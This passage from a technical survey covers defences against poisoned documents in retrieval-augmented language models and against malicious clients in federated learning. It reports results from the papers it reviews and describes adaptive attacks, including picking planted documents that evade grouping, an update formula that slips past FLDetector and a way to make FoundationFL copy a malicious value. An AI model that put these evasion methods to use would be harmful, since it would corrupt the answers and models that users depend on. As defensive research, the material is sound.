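3. Group the documents, using the middle of that gap as the distance limit. If the limit would be above about 0.70, don't group them at all.
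4. Score every group of at least three documents. Larger groups, tighter groups and groups closer to the question score higher.
5. Remove the group with the highest score.

In one example, the question is which title a football statistics federation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted documents call him the world's best defender instead of the best goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances run from 0.32 to 0.36, and the next-smallest distance is 0.61. The limit is therefore about 0.49, which puts the five planted documents in one group and leaves every other document ungrouped. GuardRAG removes the group, and the model answers correctly.

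A second, less successful example used the question of which county the town of Macungie is in. GuardRAG grouped five planted documents with four honest ones and removed all nine. The model still answered correctly, although the only document left was irrelevant.

GuardRAG has no minimum score for removal, so it discards a group whenever one has three or more members, even if no attacker is present. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct documents to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents it retrieved. The share of correct answers fell from 90% with the unmodified collection to 72%.

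### Attackers who knew about GuardRAG

Jiao and colleagues tested two attacks designed to break up the group. In the first, the attacker split five planted documents into a set of three and a set of two with different content. In the second, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less alike but still easy to retrieve. The table compares both attacks with PoisonedRAG, which does not adapt to the defence. The figures are percentages for Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

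| Attack | Planted documents removed | Success, no defence | Success, GuardRAG | Correct answers, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 100 | 77 | 6 | 88 |
| Split into three and two | 99 | 76 | 6 | 88 |
| Chosen with feedback | 72 | 77 | 23 | 64 |

The split probably failed to create two separate groups. GuardRAG removes only one group, so if the two sets had been separate, it could have removed at most three of the five planted documents, or 60%. It removed 99%, which suggests that the five still formed one group in almost every case. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who manages to write two distinct sets.

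The second attack was more effective, although the attacker could choose only from 15 texts it had already written. GuardRAG still blocked most attempts, but the attack succeeded almost four times as often as PoisonedRAG. The results do not show what a longer search would achieve.

An attacker could also plant fewer documents, since GuardRAG never removes a group of one or two. Some attacks need only one. CorruptRAG, for example, plants a single document claiming that the correct answer is out of date. The main comparisons used three or five planted documents, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too weak when the system retrieves only a few documents.

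### PRA-RAG: a limit on how far the evidence can turn

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement among honest documents instead of resemblance among planted ones. In the main setting, the system retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins each group's embeddings into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. For each group, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie, then selects the group for which this angle is smallest. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings, or text decoded from that average if it accepts only text.

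The guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no planted document. With one planted document among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, so the condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean, so it fails. The guarantee tolerates fewer planted documents when groups are larger. With 12 retrieved documents, it tolerates two for groups of three but only one for groups of five.

PRA-RAG certifies a limit on the angle between the vectors it would select with and without the planted documents. If $R$ is the angle that still reaches a majority of groups after any permitted change, this limit is $2R$. The practical version approximates the calculation and certifies a limit of three times its estimate of $R$.

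This limit can be very loose. With one planted document, 21 groups contain it, so the calculation needs an angle wide enough to reach 50 of the 56 groups. In the main tests, the average limits on how far the evidence could turn ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. The guarantee also does not certify that the model answers correctly or that the selected group is free of planted documents. Proving the latter requires the further assumption that every group with a planted document lies some distance from most of the clean groups.

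PRA-RAG did much better against the attacks tested than the guarantee requires. On the MS-MARCO dataset with Vicuna-7B, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33% to 1% and raised accuracy from 35% to 68%. But when there was no attack, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on MS-MARCO and from 67% to 53% on the Natural Questions dataset.

Tan and colleagues tested four existing attacks with their default settings. None of them adapted to PRA-RAG, so its resistance to an attacker who knows the method remains untested. The extra assumption is an obvious target for such an attacker, who could try to write a false document whose embedding lies among the honest ones.

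### RAGPart: averaging the parts of a document

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) try to stop planted documents from being retrieved. They consider an attacker who inserts text into an irrelevant document to make the search rank it highly. The inserted text may affect only part of the document, whereas the parts of an honest document usually have similar embeddings.

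RAGPart divides each document into fragments and embeds them separately. With five fragments, it can form ten combinations of three, and it averages the embeddings in each. It then runs one search per combination and keeps the documents that appear most often. Averaging after embedding gives a poisoned fragment less influence than joining the texts before embedding would.

RAGPart's guarantee depends on how many fragments of a document the attacker has poisoned. Suppose that two of the five are poisoned:

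| Poisoned fragments in the combination | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 6 |
| Two | 3 |

If it takes two poisoned fragments to mislead the search, the attacker controls only three of the ten combinations, so a single planted document loses the majority vote. If one poisoned fragment is enough, the attacker controls nine and the guarantee fails. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one fragment does no harm, but do not prove it for any search model. The condition is stricter with several planted documents, and in this example the guarantee covers two but not three.

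PRA-RAG certifies a limit on the effect of planted documents that the search has already retrieved, while RAGPart certifies a condition under which the search does not retrieve them, but neither guarantees a correct answer.

The companion method, RAGMask, has no such guarantee. It hides short stretches of each retrieved document, one at a time, and measures how much the document's similarity to the question falls. It removes any stretch that causes a large fall when hidden, then ranks the documents again.

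Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both methods reduced the success of four attacks on two datasets. One attack scatters its inserted words through the document, which could poison many fragments at once. Another, AdvRAGgen, trains a language model to rewrite a planted document so that it reads naturally and still ranks highly. Its text was more predictable than clean documents, with a perplexity of 74 compared with 143 on Natural Questions, so a filter for unpredictable text would miss it.

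AdvRAGgen trains against the search model, though, and none of the four attacks was optimised to pass RAGPart or RAGMask. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that such an attack on RAGPart would be difficult because a single fragment would need an unusually long embedding to dominate the average, which the system could detect. They did not test this argument with an attacker who knew the defence.

An attacker may not need to hide anything in a fragment of a document. For the question "What is the capital of France?", a document stating that it is Berlin is relevant from beginning to end. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot stop such documents, because the search model measures a text's relevance to the question, not its truth.

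## What the large comparisons found

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own attack or defence, who chose the aggregation rules, datasets and number of malicious clients. Broader comparisons reach different conclusions about how serious the threat is, largely because they assume different attackers.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* to find out which attacks matter in production. They list eight possible untargeted attackers, who differ in whether they poison data or updates, whether they see the shared model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Two are impossible, because anyone who can rewrite a client's updates can also see the model. Three make little sense, because an attacker who has broken into a device would use the strongest method available, which is to rewrite its updates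 repeatedly. A sixth is ruled out because it would have to adapt its data to a model it cannot see. That leaves an attacker who poisons data once, on up to 0.1% of clients, and one who repeatedly poisons updates, on up to 0.01%.

These percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not measurements, and are supported by an argument about cost. The attacker must buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent an undetected network of hacked devices, or build a new one. It must then hide from malware scanners and keep its code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An attacker who could plausibly reach tens of per cent, such as an insider at the app's developer, would probably control the server too.

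However, an attacker may not have to break into anyone's phone, because PoisonedFL needs only fake clients, which are cheap to run. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider already keeps fake clients out, so their figures apply only to systems that do. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it uses federated learning.

The percentage of clients that an attacker could realistically control also depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, controlling 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million. In a system with 1,000 genuine clients, the smallest that Shejwalkar and colleagues count as a large-scale deployment of this kind, an attacker could make up 20% of all clients by adding 250 phones for $6,250.

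### What small shares of attackers did

Shejwalkar and colleagues also designed stronger attacks for their two realistic attackers. The data poisoner flips labels on a much larger dataset than an honest client would have, since the server cannot see how many examples a client used. More mislabelled data produces longer and more harmful updates. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker has to use less data than an honest client. Honest clients in FEMNIST held about 24 images each, and Multi-Krum accepted most poisoned updates only when the attacker trained on about 10.

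The model poisoner uses gradient ascent, training the shared model to increase its error. It rescales the resulting update to the average length of the honest updates, then tries larger multiples and keeps the one that moves the server's result farthest from their average.

The tests used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 or 50 of them per round. At the realistic shares of malicious clients, accuracy fell by at most one point under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, which only shortens long updates. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm bounding is enough for large deployments. Norm bounding takes hardly more computation than a plain mean.

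The paper also describes the plain mean as highly robust in production, but the evidence for this is weaker. When 0.01% of clients rewrote their updates, accuracy under the mean fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another.

The mean withstood the attacks mainly because the server rarely picked an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. The paper notes that production systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. The study also measures accuracy in the best round of training, so a model that an attacker destroys halfway through is still scored on its earlier accuracy.

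For small groups of banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, which had no effect even when the server simply averaged the participants' updates. They consider model poisoning impractical there because the participants have contracts with one another and maintain their software professionally.

### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

The benchmark in *SoK* uses much larger shares of attackers, up to 24 malicious clients among 50. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with identical and heterogeneous data distributions. They tested two of the three training algorithms their software supports, FedSGD, in which clients take one training step before sending an update, and FedOpt, in which they take several. These choices give 2,040 combinations.

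The table covers nine of the defences and the plain mean. The first four columns of figures show accuracy under model poisoning, averaged over eight attacks and both training algorithms. The last two show the attack success rate, averaged over seven data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors. All figures are percentages.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST, same distribution | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, same distribution | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
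|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 77 | 58 |
| Krum | 71 | 46 | 70 | 51 | 29 | 9 |
| Multi-Krum | 68 | 47 | 70 | 59 | 33 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 74 | 44 | 63 | 60 | 69 | 62 |
| Median | 89 | 56 | 72 | 66 | 42 | 55 |
| Bulyan | 68 | 45 | 69 | 57 | 28 | 11 |
| Centred clipping | 79 | 55 | 65 | 59 | 74 | 60 |
| DnC | 96 | 70 | 76 | 64 | 53 | 18 |
| FLTrust | 94 | 90 | 74 | 70 | 19 | 46 |
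| FLAME | 90 | 63 | 75 | 60 | 22 | 18 |

When clients had similar data, DnC, FLTrust and FLAME resisted model poisoning best. When their data differed, only FLTrust stayed close to its earlier accuracy on both datasets, while DnC and FLAME each lost more than 25 points on MNIST. FLTrust has an advantage here because its server holds clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data.

Heterogeneity also changed which attacks did the most damage. On MNIST with FedSGD, average accuracy across the defences fell from 87% with similar data to 28% with heterogeneous data under Min-Max, and from 88% to 26% under Min-Sum. Both attacks can make larger changes when honest clients' updates differ more. Random noise did slightly less damage with heterogeneous data.

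The ranking is different for backdoors and other targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan kept the attack success rate near 10%, while attacks succeeded 46% of the time against FLTrust. But the benchmark uses the Little Is Enough attack only to lower accuracy, so Krum's low rate does not include the backdoor version of that attack, which Krum failed to stop.

Averaging across defences also makes crude attacks look stronger. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy from 71% to 50%, as much as the Fang attack did, while Little Is Enough lowered it only to 70%. Noise can lower the average substantially by defeating only the weak defences. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result for Little Is Enough to its formula, which gave a shift too small for CIFAR-10, but an attacker could have tried larger shifts.

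The benchmark includes attacks designed for Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and Bulyan, but none designed for DnC, FLTrust or FLAME, the three defences that did best against model poisoning. Its 15 attacks also leave out BAPerturb and the tailored attack of Yang and colleagues, which got past DnC and FLAME. The benchmark may therefore overstate the lead of these three defences.

In a separate test on MNIST, Krum lost about 35 points of accuracy as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%, while FLTrust and DnC each lost about one point. The 48% share just exceeds the maximum that Krum's guarantee allows.

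### How weak tests flatter a defence

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test defences in the first place. For *Decoding FL Defenses*, they reviewed 50 papers and identified six common pitfalls:

- **Easy data.** About 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST.
- **Similar clients.** About half used clients with identical data distributions.
- **Slow training.** About 40% used FedSGD, which needs many more rounds than FedAvg, in which clients train for longer before sending an update.
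- **Small systems.** Only 24% tested a large population from which the server picks a few clients per round.
- **Simple attacks.** About 40% relied on attacks such as random noise or label flipping.
- **Overall accuracy only.** Only 4% examined results for individual clients.

They then removed these pitfalls from tests of existing defences. With 20% of clients malicious, the Fang attack reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by less than one point on MNIST with FedAvg, but by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used only MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean stops the attack.

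The results also depend on how the researcher divides the data among clients. One common method gives all clients about the same number of examples and nearly always some from every class. Another, based on the Dirichlet distribution, varies both the number of examples and the classes, as real datasets do. On Fashion-MNIST with the most heterogeneous settings, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under the Fang attack with the first method and 59% with the second. The stronger attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reduced accuracy with the second method to 51%.

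Slow training, by contrast, can make a defence look weaker, because attackers have more rounds to do damage. In an earlier study that trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, the Fang attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced accuracy only to 96%.

This also affected FedRecover, a method that repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that honest clients would have sent. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy, while training a new model from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%.

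The clearest change came from an adaptive attack on FLDetector. The attacker predicts its own next update in the same way as the server does, then adds a harmful change of an acceptable size:

$$g'_t=g_{t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})+r\,\frac{p}{\|p\|}$$

Here $g_{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $H$ is an estimate of how the gradient changes as the model moves, $p$ is a harmful direction, and $r$ is the average prediction error for clients' updates. The malicious update therefore differs from its predicted value by a typical amount. FLDetector failed to detect at least some attackers in every setup except one, and on FEMNIST it detected none of them.

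Khan and colleagues did not avoid every pitfall themselves. They tested the plain mean on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, treating more than 300,000 users as clients. The Fang attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. But at 2%, with 50 clients per round, about 64% of rounds would include at least one attacker, who could send a far larger update because the server only averages what it receives. The server's optimiser, Adam, might have reduced the damage by limiting the size of each step, but this test doesn't show whether the mean withstands the strongest available attack.

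### Old rules with added copies

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) respond to the succession of broken defences with a question, *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* They propose to keep the median and the trimmed mean but make the updates more uniform before applying them. Their method, FoundationFL, works as follows:

1. For each parameter, find the highest and the lowest value that any client sent. These values form two extreme vectors.
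2. Give each client a score equal to the distance from its update to the nearer extreme vector.
3. Take the update with the highest score and make $n/2$ copies of it.
4. Apply the median or trimmed mean to the clients' updates and the copies together.

With 20% of clients malicious, this reduced the damage from the attack that Fang and colleagues built for the trimmed mean in 2019. The error under the trimmed mean fell from 0.27 to 0.05 on MNIST, from 0.47 to 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.47 to 0.21 on Purchase. But when the server instead added random updates drawn from the clients' average and spread, the error on MNIST rose to 0.91.

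The attack was adaptive against the trimmed mean, but neither it nor the other six attacks in the main comparison were designed to influence which update FoundationFL copies. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update but cannot see the copies, because they stay on the server. But this attacker could calculate the copies from the clients' updates.

It could also make the server copy a malicious update. Suppose eight honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two attackers send $-100$ and $-49$. The extremes are $-100$ and 1.2. Since $-49$ is about 50 from the nearer extreme, while no honest value is more than 0.4 away, the server adds five copies of $-49$. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values then gives about $-22$. Without the copies, it would have dropped both attackers' values and given about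 0.95. The median only falls from 0.95 to 0.8.

The paper is inconsistent about the score, because it also states that a high score suggests a malicious update. But choosing the lowest score would not help, since an attacker whose values are the lowest for every parameter scores zero. The convergence proof does not settle the matter either, because it assumes the added updates come from clean data held by the server.

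### What a fair adaptive test requires

Researchers need to describe the attacker in enough detail for a reader to judge whether a provider could face one like it. The percentage of malicious clients is not enough, because the number of devices determines the attack's cost and the number of clients per round determines how often an attacker takes part. Researchers should also state whether outsiders can register fake clients and what the attacker can see.

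The attack must then target this defence, including every step before the final average. For FoundationFL, this means trying to influence which update is copied as well as attacking the median. For a defence with memory, it means planning over many rounds. The researcher should tune the attack's strength on each dataset and report how many malicious updates pass and how much damage they do. The researcher should also include simple attacks, since an attack with too many evasion constraints may do less harm than plain noise.

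The data should include at least one difficult task and clients who differ, as real users do, in how much data they have and which classes it covers. Khan and colleagues recommend FEMNIST and Stack Overflow because each client's data comes from a real person. They also recommend a fast training algorithm because a slow one gives the attacker extra time.

Each result should be compared with an unattacked run using the same defence and another using the plain mean. Both comparisons should use the final model as well as the best one, because a provider may not know which round came before the damage. They should also include accuracy for individual clients and classes. If a class makes up 1% of the test data, a model can get every example of it wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.
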